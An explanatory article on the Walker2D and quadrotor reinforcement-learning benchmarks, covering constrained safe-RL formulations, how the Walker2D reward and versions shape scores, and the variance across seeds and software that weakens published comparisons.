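# Quadrotor and Walker2D benchmarks in reinforcement learning: what they test and how they are used to study safe policies

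## How simulated robots are used to test learned controllers and their safety

Walker2D and the simulated quadrotor are two standard test tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Walker2D is a two-legged figure that has to walk forward in a vertical plane. The quadrotor is a drone with four fixed rotors that has to hover, follow a path or avoid obstacles. Both tasks replace the hardware with a physics simulator, which computes how bodies move under forces and contacts. Researchers use the tasks to compare learning algorithms. They can also add limits on speed, position or motor commands to test whether a learned controller stays within them while doing its task.

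### Learning in a simulator

At each step of learning, the program reads the robot's state (joint angles, speeds, height and so on), sends a motor command, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The policy is the rule that turns what the robot observes into a command. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the rewards. As Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), control theory calls the decision-maker the controller and the thing it acts on the plant.

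An episode is one run of the task, from a start state to a fall, a crash or the time limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that run. How an episode ends affects what the robot learns. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes termination, where the robot reaches a state that ends the task, from truncation, where time runs out. In the paper's example of a racing car, if the episode terminates at the finish line, the best policy may cross the line on course for a crash, because nothing afterward counts toward the return. If the episode is truncated there, the algorithm estimates the rewards that would have followed, and the car learns to drive as though the race continued.

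Control is continuous when the command consists of real numbers, such as a torque for each joint or a thrust for each rotor. There are infinitely many possible commands, so an algorithm cannot score every one and take the best, as it could with a short list of options like the buttons of a game. The policy network therefore usually outputs the numbers directly.

A benchmark is a task that everyone runs in the same form, so that scores from different laboratories are comparable. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) provided a shared collection of such tasks, each with a version number and all with the same interface. Its maintained successor, Gymnasium, has eleven robot tasks, including Walker2D, that run on the MuJoCo simulator. By convention, any change that alters a task's behaviour brings a new version number, so careful researchers report whether they used Walker2d-v4 or Walker2d-v5.

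Two training runs of the same algorithm on the same task can produce very different results because the network's initial weights, the start states and the commands the policy tries are partly random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices for each run. Murphy warns that the variation between runs can make it hard to draw valid conclusions, and recommends reporting a trimmed average with a stated uncertainty. Safety studies commonly use only three seeds per result, so chance can still affect their results considerably.

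### A separate signal for safety

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (November 2019), the OpenAI researchers Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, meaning trial-and-error learning without unacceptable harm. They argued against writing safety rules as reward penalties, such as one subtracted whenever a walker exceeds a speed limit. They also released Safety Gym, a suite of tasks in which simulated robots move among hazards.

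The usual form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Every step yields two numbers: a reward, and a cost that is typically 1 if the step breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. In notation close to that of Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, which describes the successor to Safety Gym, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of the policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost per episode, and b is the cost limit. Both expectations are averages over the start state, any noise in the simulator, and any randomness in the policy. A task may have several costs, each with its own limit. The solution is the policy with the highest expected return among those that meet every limit.

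Ray and colleagues criticized the penalty for two reasons. First, nobody can work out beforehand which penalty weight will produce a desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the robot learns to break the rule, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, a fixed weight does not keep the robot safe while it is learning, even if the final policy is safe. They added that a safety requirement usually has a point beyond which further improvement in safety brings no useful gain, and a limit can be set at that point. A rule such as "do not strike a person" also stays the same when the robot's task changes.

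Critics of the approach fairly objected that someone still has to write the cost function, so mistakes once made in the reward can now be made in the cost. Ray and colleagues answered that algorithms can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also conjectured that separate costs would make safety rules easier to learn and to transfer to new tasks, but their experiments did not test this.

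Ray and colleagues measured how much return algorithms lose when they try to keep cost under a limit. They normalised results across 18 tasks so that PPO, an unconstrained algorithm, had a return of 1 and an excess cost over the limit of 1. Adding the Lagrangian method, which trains on reward minus a weighted cost and raises the weight while the cost is too high, reduced the excess to 0.026 and the return to 0.24. Constrained policy optimisation, which tries to enforce the limit at each update, had a return of 0.784 and an excess of 0.593. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, which must first learn to walk, PPO with the Lagrangian method earned a normalised return of 0.0. The Lagrangian method still uses a penalty weight, but the algorithm searches for it, and the designer instead specifies a cost limit, which has a meaning outside the program.

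In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint and count the limit on expected total cost among the most popular. They explain that it is popular because total cost has the same form as return. The value of "reward plus weighted cost" is therefore the value of the reward plus the weighted value of the cost, and existing algorithms need little change. This makes the limit convenient to use, but neither convenience nor the strong case for separating cost from reward justifies averaging the cost. Ray and colleagues themselves observed that the framework also allows limits on the probability of a bad episode or on the worst episodes.

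### What a limit on the average permits

The Safety Gym experiments used a limit of 25 violating steps per 1,000-step episode. A policy could break the rule on 25 steps in every episode, or on 250 steps in one episode out of ten and never in the other nine. Either way it averages 25 violating steps per episode and meets the limit, so a table of average costs would not show the difference.

The two policies have the same average cost, but which is safer depends on what a violating step does. If a single violating step causes a collision, the first policy crashes every time and the second crashes one time in ten. If the harm builds up, as when a motor overheats after 100 steps above its rated current, the first policy never causes damage and the second causes it one time in ten.

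The limit does restrict how often severe episodes can occur. Because costs are never negative, a policy with an average cost of 25 per episode can have 250 or more violating steps in at most one episode in ten, which is exactly how often the second policy does. A policy could also break the rule on all 1,000 steps of one episode in forty and still comply. A short test might miss this kind of behaviour. Ten independent test episodes of the second policy have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of containing no violations.

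This is the main objection to the average limit, and recent papers stress it. *SteinGate* (2026), which develops a training method aimed at the worst outcomes, argues that a policy can offset rare, catastrophic failures with many safe runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, add that the Lagrangian method adjusts its weight during training using only the average cost, so two policies with equal averages get the same correction, however bad their worst episodes are.

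Tetteh and Fleming also measured how bad those episodes are by running each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaging the cost of the ten worst, a quantity known as conditional value at risk. For five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, this figure was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit of 25. Nearly all of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so the figures are somewhat weaker evidence that a policy can meet an average limit and still have very bad episodes. Constrained policy optimisation on the task PointGoal1 is a clearer example, with an average cost of 19, within the limit, and 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms, so high performance did not compensate for its bad episodes. On Walker2D with a speed limit, the worst episodes were much milder, with one Lagrangian method averaging 1.6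 violating steps overall and 6.8 in its worst tenth. The gap between average and worst case therefore has to be measured on each task, rather than inferred for walking from the navigation results.

### No violations, and proof of none

A stricter requirement is that the policy obey the rule at every step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many real constraints have this form. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface, and letting go safely on other occasions does not make up for breaking one. The limit in the formula then applies to the cost of each step instead of the expected sum.

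The two requirements are equivalent when b is zero, because if costs cannot be negative and their expected total is zero, violations have probability zero. However, designers seldom set b to zero. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, caution that such a tight limit may lead to poor returns. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests strict limits where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision, and looser limits where the system can recover, such as when it slightly exceeds a speed limit.

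Observing no violations is weaker than proving that none can occur. A policy that fails in three episodes out of a hundred has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 test episodes without a fault. The third and strongest requirement is a proof that covers every permitted start state. A drone one metre below a ceiling has not yet violated a safety constraint, but if it is climbing too fast for any available thrust to stop it, no controller can prevent a collision. A proof has to exclude such states from the permitted start states, usually by identifying a control-invariant set, the states from which some allowed sequence of commands keeps the system safe for ever.

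Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) rank safety similarly in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, with penalties and average limits at the lowest level, constraint satisfaction with a stated probability in the middle, and guaranteed satisfaction at the top. They also stress that any guarantee depends on the assumptions in the problem statement. Among the methods with guarantees in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, some assume access to the true equations of motion, while others assume a linear cost function or dynamics that change only gradually with the state. Such a guarantee applies to a real robot only to the extent that its assumptions hold there. Counting violations requires no model, but the count covers only the episodes that were run.

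### During training and afterwards

Each of these requirements can apply only to the finished policy or to every policy the robot runs while it learns. Zhao and colleagues classify the field's methods by this difference. Methods that aim for safety only after convergence can explore freely, which makes learning efficient. Keeping the robot safe throughout training requires prior knowledge or a safe initial policy, and these methods explore more cautiously.

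Ray and colleagues proposed reporting the two separately, and measured safety in training by the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. An average of 25 violations per 1,000 steps is a rate of 0.025. Most of their robots trained for ten million steps, so a run that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would still contain 250,000 violating steps. These violations do no damage in a simulator, but they become serious if the robot learns on real hardware, which Ray and colleagues expected to become more common as researchers took on problems that are hard to simulate.

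Strict safety during training is hard to achieve with neural networks. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) states that it is typically impossible to guarantee that the learner will never run a policy that breaks the constraint. According to Ray and colleagues, this is partly because standard algorithms that store no past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. Papers that promise safe learning may mean only that it is safe on average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy chosen for execution to meet the cost limit, with high probability, but the limit applies to expected cost, so single runs may exceed it.

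The 2025 review of Lyapunov and barrier methods recommends combining soft limits during training with a strict safety filter at run time for robots that learn in simulation and work elsewhere. The filter changes the policy's command when that command would lead to a violation.

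## The Walker2D task and what its score measures

The standard Walker2D task uses a single reward for forward speed and staying upright, minus a small penalty for effort. A fall ends the episode but adds no separate penalty. The task also lacks the cost signal that safety studies add.

### The body, the commands and the clock

Walker2d-v5 is part of Gymnasium, which the Farama Foundation maintains. The foundation's reference page, *Walker2D*, describes a body with seven parts: a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet. Six hinges serve as the hips, knees and ankles. The body can move only in a plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. At each step the policy outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, one for the torque at each hinge.

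The policy controls six torques, but the walker can move in nine ways. It can bend each of its six joints, travel forwards, rise or sink, and tilt. No motor acts directly on the last three, so the policy can move or right the torso only by pushing on the ground through the feet. Control engineers call this underactuation. *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the 2015 paper that introduced the learning algorithm TRPO, gives underactuation as one reason why simulated hoppers and walkers are hard to control. The other reason is contact with the ground. The force on a foot appears abruptly when the foot lands, so a slight change in the commands can determine whether a step holds or slips.

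The policy observes 17 numbers. Eight are positions, which give the height of the torso, its tilt and the six joint angles. The other nine are the velocities for these eight and for the horizontal position, clipped to between −10 and 10. The horizontal position itself is left out by default, which encourages the same gait wherever the walker is. The policy also gets no reading of the force on the feet, so it has to infer contact from how the joints move. The observations have no noise or delay.

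The simulator advances in increments of 0.002 seconds and holds each command for four of them, so one step lasts 0.008 seconds and the policy issues 125 commands per second. An episode has at most 1,000 steps, or 8 seconds. The walker starts upright and almost still, with its torso at 1.25 metres and random offsets of at most 0.005 in each position and velocity. An offset of 0.005 radians in a joint angle is about 0.3 degrees, so all episodes start from nearly the same pose.

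An episode ends early if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres, or if the torso tilts by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) in either direction. The task defines a fall only by these limits, so a walker that stumbles, leans 50 degrees and recovers does not count as having fallen.

### Working out a score

The reward for one step is

r = 1 + v − 0.001 ‖a‖²

The 1 is a bonus for being upright, which the documentation calls the healthy reward. The second term, v, is the torso's forward speed in metres per second, measured as the distance covered during the step divided by the step's length of 0.008 seconds. The last term is the control cost, where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the six commands. Since no command exceeds 1 in magnitude, the control cost is at most 0.006 per step, or 6 points over a full episode, which is small enough to ignore in a rough calculation.

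What remains has a simple form. A second upright contains 125 steps and earns 125 points. A metre of progress also earns 125 points, whether the walker covers it quickly or slowly, because dividing by 0.008 is the same as multiplying by 125. So

return ≈ 125 × (seconds upright + metres travelled)

| Behaviour | Seconds upright | Metres travelled | Approximate return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunges at 5 m/s, falls after one second | 1 | 5 | 750 |
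| Stands still for the full episode | 8 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Walks at 1 m/s for the full episode | 8 | 8 | 2,000 |
| Runs at 5 m/s, falls halfway | 4 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Moves at 3 m/s for the full episode | 8 | 24 | 4,000 |
| Runs at 5 m/s for the full episode | 8 | 40 | 6,000 |

A score near 1,000 is therefore poor, although it compares well with a random policy's score. More troubling, the third and fourth rows show that a runner that falls in every episode earns one and a half times as much reward as a slow walker that never falls. A walker that falls loses only the reward it would have earned in the time left, and a fast enough runner has already earned enough to make up for that.

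Policies that fall at very different rates can have the same published average return. A policy that always moves at 2.5 m/s and never falls can average 3,500, and so can one that runs at 5 m/s for the full episode in half its episodes and falls after 1.3 seconds in the other half. To tell them apart, readers need the episode lengths or the number of falls as well as the return.

The upright bonus matters most early in training, when the policy cannot yet walk. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar walker trained without the bonus. Its reward was forward speed minus a control cost, so any lunge scored higher than standing still, which scored zero. REINFORCE, a simple early algorithm, produced policies that jumped forward and fell over instead of learning a stable gait. Under the Walker2D reward, the lunge in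 the table scores lower than standing still and would have to last 1.3 seconds to match it. Even with the bonus, a policy can get stuck standing still, because its first clumsy attempts at a step may lower the return.

### Abilities that the score rewards and ignores

To earn a high return, the walker must keep its balance, because an early fall forfeits the remaining points for both staying upright and moving forward. It must also coordinate six joints at 125 commands per second and time its contact with the ground well. Beyond that, the return rises with speed, with no target or upper limit.

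The Walker2D score leaves out much of what matters in a real walking machine. The walker cannot turn, and it faces no slopes, steps or obstacles. It never has to get up, because the episode ends when it falls. The reward has no term for the style of the gait, so hopping, skipping and walking at the same speed score the same. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) penalized its walker for striking the ground hard with its feet, to encourage a smooth walk instead of a hop.

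The Walker2D score barely penalizes wear and energy use, so a policy that would overheat a physical robot's motors loses almost no points for it. Driving all six joints at full torque subtracts 0.006 points per step, which the walker can recover by moving 6 millimetres per second faster. Users can change the penalty's weight of 0.001, but papers that report a plain Walker2D score normally keep it. Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D*, a variant for studying trade-offs, reports speed and control cost as two separate rewards.

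### Where the walker came from

The model is usually credited to Tom Erez, Yuval Tassa and Emanuel Todorov, but it is unclear whether they designed a two-legged version. Gym Library's *Walker2D*, the reference page for the older version 4, says the task adds a second set of legs to a one-legged hopper based on their work. The page names a manuscript on "nonlinear periodic tasks", which Duan and colleagues list as under review in 2011. The paper that the three researchers published under a similar title, *Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Periodic Tasks with Contacts*, contains only a hopper, with three body segments and two motors. Duan and colleagues cite the manuscript for both their walker and their hopper, so it may have included a two-legged model that the published version left out.

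In the published paper, the hopper's controller planned each movement with a model of the body, an approach known as model predictive control (MPC), rather than learning by trial and error. It aimed for a steady 1 m/s, and its objective penalized going faster as much as going slower. When Erez and colleagues threw the hopper to the ground, it stood up and resumed hopping. It also kept hopping after they lengthened its top segment by 60 per cent without updating the planner's model. When the hopper became a standard learning task, a reward for going as fast as possible replaced the target speed, and the task no longer included recovery from a fall.

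The hopper experiments also help explain why a short-sighted controller would lunge. Ordinary MPC with a short planning horizon failed on the hopper task. Landing slows the hopper down, so the best short plan was to pull the leg up and stay in the air a few moments longer. By the time landing was unavoidable, the leg was contorted and the controller had no time to plan a way out. The REINFORCE policies that jumped and fell made a similar trade, gaining speed immediately but giving up everything that would have followed.

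Duan and colleagues released their walker in April 2016 as part of rllab, a suite of 31 control tasks. OpenAI Gym followed within months and adapted a few of its robot tasks from rllab. The two walkers have the same limits on height and tilt, so they very likely have a common origin, but their scores are on different scales. The rllab walker had 21-dimensional observations, episodes of 500 steps and no bonus for staying upright. A walker moving steadily at 3 m/s would earn about 1,500 points in rllab and about 4,000 in Walker2D.

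### Versions, and two faults in the older ones

Walker2D has gone through six versions since 2016.

| Version | Released | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 2016 | First release in OpenAI Gym |
| v1 | Soon after v0 | Time limit raised to 1,000 steps |
| v2 | 2018 | Newer software link to the simulator |
| v3 | 2018 | Adjustable reward weights and start noise |
| v4 | After MuJoCo became open source in 2022 | MuJoCo's own Python module |
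| v5 | With Gymnasium 1.0.0 | Equal foot friction, corrected upright bonus, support for other robot models |

The most consequential fault was that in versions 2 to 4 the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. The coefficient is the ratio between the sideways force a foot can bear before it slides and the force pressing it down. With 100 newtons pressing on each foot, the left would hold against 190 newtons of sideways force and the right against only 90. Version 5 gives both feet 1.9, so the right foot slides less and takes more force to drag. Under the old values, a policy had a reason to use its legs differently, for instance by pushing off with the left foot and letting the right one slip. A lopsided gait in an older video may therefore be a sensible response to the unequal friction.

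The other fault was that the walker received the upright bonus on every step, including steps on which it had already fallen. This has little effect on the score, because by default the episode ends on the first such step, so the error added at most one point per fall. It may matter more for learning, since the walker received the same bonus on the step that should signal failure as on every other step. The Farama Foundation reported in its announcement of version 5 that correcting the bonus across its robot tasks led to faster learning.

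How comparable scores are depends on which versions produced them. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo*, the overview page for all eleven robot tasks, versions 2 and 3 perform identically under default settings. Version 4 uses a newer simulator, but according to the page its results are still comparable for every robot except the four-legged ant and the humanoids. Walker2D scores from version 5 are not comparable with earlier ones. If a paper using version 5 scores a few hundred points higher than one using version 4, the gain could come from the algorithm, the change to the right foot, or both.

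Two experiments that use the same version of Walker2D can still differ. Since version 3, users have been able to change the reward weights, the fall limits and the start noise, and version 5 also lets them replace the whole body, all under the same task name. The simulator's results also change slightly between releases because it performs its arithmetic in a different order, so repeating a run exactly requires the same simulator release as well as the same seed.

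### A different walker with a similar name

The DeepMind Control Suite, another widely used collection built on MuJoCo, has a planar two-legged robot called Walker. It also takes six motor commands, and papers sometimes refer to both robots as "the walker". *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes the Control Suite robot's state as 24 numbers and uses the robot for four tasks: stand, walk, run and flip. The reward for standing depends on an upright torso and a minimum height. Walking and running add a capped reward for reaching a minimum forward speed, whereas Walker2D's reward keeps increasing with speed. The flip task rewards angular momentum, which would soon end the episode in Walker2D.

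There is some direct evidence that such differences affect conclusions about algorithms. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared variants of the one-legged hopper and found that the choice of benchmark suite can drastically change how well an algorithm appears to perform. The paper concludes that the hoppers do not seem to represent one another. It did not test the walkers, but they differ in the same kinds of ways, so a ranking of algorithms on one walker may not hold on the other.

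### Current scores and how much room is left

*Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) uses version 5 to compare a new algorithm, AA-PDA, with PPO, the unconstrained algorithm that Ray and colleagues used for comparison. Each algorithm trained for one million steps, or a little over two hours of simulated movement, with ten seeds. PPO averaged 3,797 points and AA-PDA 3,642. If no episode ended in a fall, these scores correspond to speeds of about 2.8 and 2.6 m/s.

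The difference between the two scores is weak evidence that either algorithm is better. The paper reports margins of two standard errors, 544 points for PPO and 844 for AA-PDA, so the ranges overlap almost entirely. The algorithms were much easier to tell apart on other bodies. On the four-legged ant, AA-PDA scored 2,625 and PPO scored 1,115. On the humanoid, after three million steps, AA-PDA scored 5,180 and PPO scored 942. These results suggest that Walker2D was poorly suited to comparing the two algorithms, partly because returns varied so much from seed to seed.

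These scores are also not the highest achieved on the task. PPO learns only from the latest runs of its current policy and then discards them. Algorithms such as TD3 and SAC store past experience and reuse it, which usually lets them learn more from the same number of steps. The Farama Foundation announcement says TD3 and SAC can solve even the most complex MuJoCo tasks, and gives this as a reason the field needs harder ones. It does not define "solve" by a score, and Walker2D has no natural score at which it counts as solved, because a faster gait always earns more.

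Whether the task is saturated therefore depends on what it is used to test. It has long been close to saturated as a test of whether a learning algorithm can make a simulated biped walk at all. In the 2016 experiments by Duan and colleagues, the best algorithm on the walker averaged 1,383 points over all of training. With 500 steps per episode and no upright bonus, that implies an average speed of at least 2.8 m/s, about what PPO reached on version 5 a decade later. But the earlier result took 25 million steps, and the two bodies and rewards differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

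Algorithms still differ in how many training steps they need and in what share of their runs end in a good gait. *OpenAI Gym* already recommended considering learning time as well as final performance, because anyone with enough computing power can raise the final score, and the comparison then measures computing power rather than the quality of the algorithms. It suggested counting the episodes an algorithm needs to reach a threshold, such as 90 per cent of what a very heavily trained policy achieves. It also pointed out that the benchmark has no hidden test set, so an algorithm's settings can end up tuned to the tasks used to judge it. This is a serious concern for small improvements in the Walker2D score, because researchers have been publishing results on the same task for ten years.

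Researchers still use the task, though in different versions. *Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method* (2025) tests on Walker2d-v5, while *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) uses a harder variant of Walker2d-v4. One policy has to control ten walkers whose body masses range from about half to two and a half times the standard value, and the observations do not include the mass. The reported returns come from the same ten bodies used in training, so they measure how well the policy controls bodies it was trained on, not unfamiliar ones.

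The simulated body also limits what we can learn about robots from any of these scores. In its announcement, the foundation dates the models to around 2012 and calls them unrealistic compared with actual robots. Version 5 can load models of commercial robots instead, but for two-legged ones the foundation recommends starting from the three-dimensional Humanoid task rather than Walker2D.

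## What a high Walker2D score does not show

Since 2017, several groups have tested the Walker2D benchmark itself. They trained much simpler policies than usual, repeated runs with different seeds and software, pushed the trained walkers, and replaced the reward with human judgements. Their results show that a high score is weaker evidence than it looks about both the algorithm and the trained policy.

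### A policy of about a hundred numbers

By 2017 researchers mostly trained neural networks on the task. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, tried a linear policy instead. Each of the six torques is a weighted sum of the 17 observations plus a constant, so the policy has 108 numbers to learn, apart from the size of the random noise added during training. A small network with two layers of 64 units has about 5,700. A linear policy has no memory and cannot switch rules depending on whether a foot is down or up.

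Over three seeds, the linear policy averaged 4,881 points, compared with 5,594 for a neural network trained with TRPO. A slightly richer policy, which passes the observations through a fixed set of random sine waves and learns only how to weight the results, scored 5,631. If none of the walkers fell, these scores correspond to about 3.9 m/s for the linear policy and 4.6 m/s for the other two. The network reached 4,390 points after 14,250 episodes, while the linear policy took 36,840. The comparison is somewhat loose because the network's score came from OpenAI Gym's website, not from a run under the same conditions.

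### Random search

Mania, Guy and Recht simplified the learning algorithm as well. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), they kept the linear policy, dropped the constants, and looked for the remaining 102 weights by trying random changes. Their method, augmented random search, works as follows:

1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. Draw several random directions. Each direction δ is a set of 102 random numbers, one for each weight.
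3. For each direction, run one episode with a small multiple of δ added to the weights and one with it subtracted. Record the two returns, r₊ and r₋.
4. Rank the directions by the better of their two returns and discard the worst.
5. Move the weights along each remaining direction in proportion to r₊ − r₋, and go back to step 2.

The update in step 5 is

M ← M + (α / bσ) × Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ

where M is the table of weights, α is a step size, b is the number of directions kept, and σ is the standard deviation of their returns. Suppose a direction earns 1,500 points when added and 900 when subtracted. The weights then move along it by an amount proportional to 600. If the two returns were the other way round, the weights would move equally far in the opposite direction. The search uses only the total return of each episode, never the reward for a single step, and it needs no model of the body.

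Dividing by σ keeps the updates a reasonable size. Without this, updates on the humanoid task would have been about a thousand times larger by the 300th round than at the start, because a small change to a good policy can make the robot fall early and lose most of its return. The method also rescales each observation using its running average and spread, so a quantity with a wide range does not dominate one that barely changes.

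These additions greatly reduced the number of episodes the search needed on Walker2D. With the scaled update alone, it took 392,000 episodes to reach 4,390 points. Rescaling the observations reduced that to 89,600, and also discarding the worst directions reduced it to 24,000. Rajeswaran and colleagues needed more episodes than this for their linear policy, while TRPO needed fewer with a neural network.

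Random search improves slowly at first. After one million steps, its best average return was 894, less than a walker earns by standing still, while PPO had reached about 3,500. After five million steps, random search had reached 4,205. This was higher than the return of roughly 3,500 that Mania and colleagues read off a published graph for SAC, one of the strongest algorithms of the time.

One policy search succeeded only after the upright bonus was removed during training, because with the bonus it settled on policies that stood still for the full 1,000 steps. But when Duan and colleagues left the bonus out, REINFORCE learned to lunge and fall. The same reward term can help one algorithm and hinder another, so a Walker2D score partly measures how well an algorithm suits this reward.

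The method took little enough compute to run with 100 seeds. It succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on the other five bodies, but only 20 per cent of the time on Walker2D. Some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more training, and others were stuck in a poor gait. In the original comparison, however, all three seeds had reached the threshold. If each seed has a 20 per cent chance of success, that should happen less than 1 per cent of the time. The likely explanation is that the researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings on those same three seeds.

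A simple policy can produce a good Walker2D gait, but finding such a policy is hard. A high score therefore does not show that an algorithm can train a complicated policy. It shows that the algorithm found a good gait, which is an achievement if it happens on most seeds.

The highest score in these experiments, across all settings and the three seeds, was 11,389. To reach it, the walker, whose torso starts 1.25 metres above the ground, must average at least 10.4 m/s, about the average speed of a world-record 100-metre sprint. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht gave his impression that the MuJoCo tasks are more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than about learning reasonable ways to walk. He did not measure this, but the walker's speed makes it plausible.

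### Differences due to seeds and software

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) measured how much results vary when the algorithm stays essentially the same. They trained four algorithms on Walker2D with five seeds each and calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average return.

| Algorithm | Average return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
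| TRPO | 3,072 | 2,957 to 3,183 |
| PPO | 2,926 | 2,514 to 3,361 |
| ACKTR | 2,285 | 1,246 to 3,235 |
| DDPG | 1,582 | 901 to 2,174 |

ACKTR, a relative of TRPO, scored 44 per cent higher than DDPG, an early algorithm that reuses stored experience. But a standard significance test gave a p-value of 0.33, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time if the two algorithms were equally good.

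In another test, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The difference between the two averages was statistically significant, even though both groups used the same algorithm. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper they reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

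Software also made a large difference to scores. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO with the same network and settings. The implementations scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the half-cheetah, and 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828 on the one-legged hopper, so the third scored lowest on the half-cheetah but highest on the hopper. Henderson and colleagues did not repeat this test on the walker, but published Walker2D scores for TRPO differ just as widely. In one paper cited by Mania and colleagues, TRPO took an average of 4.8 million steps to reach 3,830 points, while in another it had about 800 points after five million.

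A more recent comparison does include the walker. The developers of OmniSafe, a library of safe-learning algorithms, checked their code against two other libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. They used a version of the walker with a speed limit, but the standard algorithms below ignore the limit and simply maximise reward. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives these averages and standard deviations:

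| Algorithm | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,806 ± 1,547 | 3,748 ± 1,833 | 3,304 ± 706 |
| TRPO | 4,100 ± 409 | 3,373 ± 962 | 4,228 ± 761 |
| Natural policy gradient | 4,055 ± 1,267 | 3,373 ± 1,049 | – |
| Policy gradient | 1,665 ± 930 | 374 ± 129 | – |

The best and worst libraries' PPO scores differ by about 500 points, which is less than the spread within any one library, so the table gives no good reason to prefer one library's PPO for the walker. The choice matters more on other bodies. On the four-legged ant, OmniSafe's PPO scored 4,296 and Stable-Baselines3's scored 1,781, while on the half-cheetah OmniSafe's scored lowest of the three. The table may also contain a mistake, since Tianshou's averages for TRPO and natural policy gradient are identical to two decimal places.

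With spreads this large, confirming a small improvement takes a great many runs. Suppose two algorithms truly differ by 500 points and the returns of single runs have a standard deviation of 1,500. A researcher would need about 140 seeds for each algorithm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the standard deviation were 400, about a dozen would be enough. The 2026 comparison of PPO and AA-PDA used ten seeds, twice as many as Henderson and colleagues, but its results still did not distinguish the two algorithms on Walker2D.

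Training length affects the score more than most of these differences do. OmniSafe's PPO averaged 6,240 on the same walker after ten million steps. A PPO score means little unless the paper also states the number of training steps.

### Similar bodies, different rankings

Running more seeds makes a ranking on one task more reliable, but it cannot show whether the ranking holds on another task. *Can we hop in general?* tested this with 30 seeds on three versions of the one-legged hopper: the Gym version, the Gym version without early termination, and the DeepMind Control Suite version. The Control Suite hopper has one more joint, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and episodes that continue after a fall.

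SAC solved the Gym hopper but struggled on the Control Suite version. MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of how the body moves and use it in training, matched or beat SAC on the Gym hopper but earned no reward on the Control Suite version. Researchers who tested on only one version would have reached opposite conclusions about whether learning a model helps, depending on which version they used.

Early termination does not seem to fully explain the result. It spares the algorithm from collecting useless experience on the ground, but removing it from the Gym hopper made only MBPO worse, while SAC and ALM scored about the same. According to the paper, another model-based algorithm, TD-MPC2, does well on the Control Suite hopper, so the result is not evidence against learned models in general.

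The type of behaviour changed too. The DIAYN algorithm is designed to learn, without a reward, many behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Its inventors had reported a range of dynamic movements on the Gym hopper. On the Control Suite hopper, it learned to collapse into different static poses, which are just as easy to tell apart and need no balance. The dynamic movements that researchers had credited to the algorithm apparently came partly from the threat of the episode ending early.

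### Pushes and unfamiliar starts

A policy can also fail on the same body it was trained with if it reaches states it didn't see in training. Every Walker2D episode starts with the walker upright and almost still, and ends if the walker falls, so a trained policy has practised little besides its own gait. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that their walkers moved very well from the usual start, but fell after even small disturbances and could not get up.

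They then changed the task. Some episodes began with the walker lying on the ground, a fall no longer ended the episode, and the new reward was

r = v − 3(h − h*)² − 0.1‖a‖²

where h is the height of the torso, h* is the desired height, and the other symbols mean the same as in the standard reward. The penalty on effort is a hundred times heavier than in the standard task. They also changed masses and joint strengths so that the robots could not solve the tasks by sheer power. All the types of policy they tried learned to get up and move forward, including the linear one, although its gait was less efficient. The best was a policy with 500 random sine waves, followed by a neural network.

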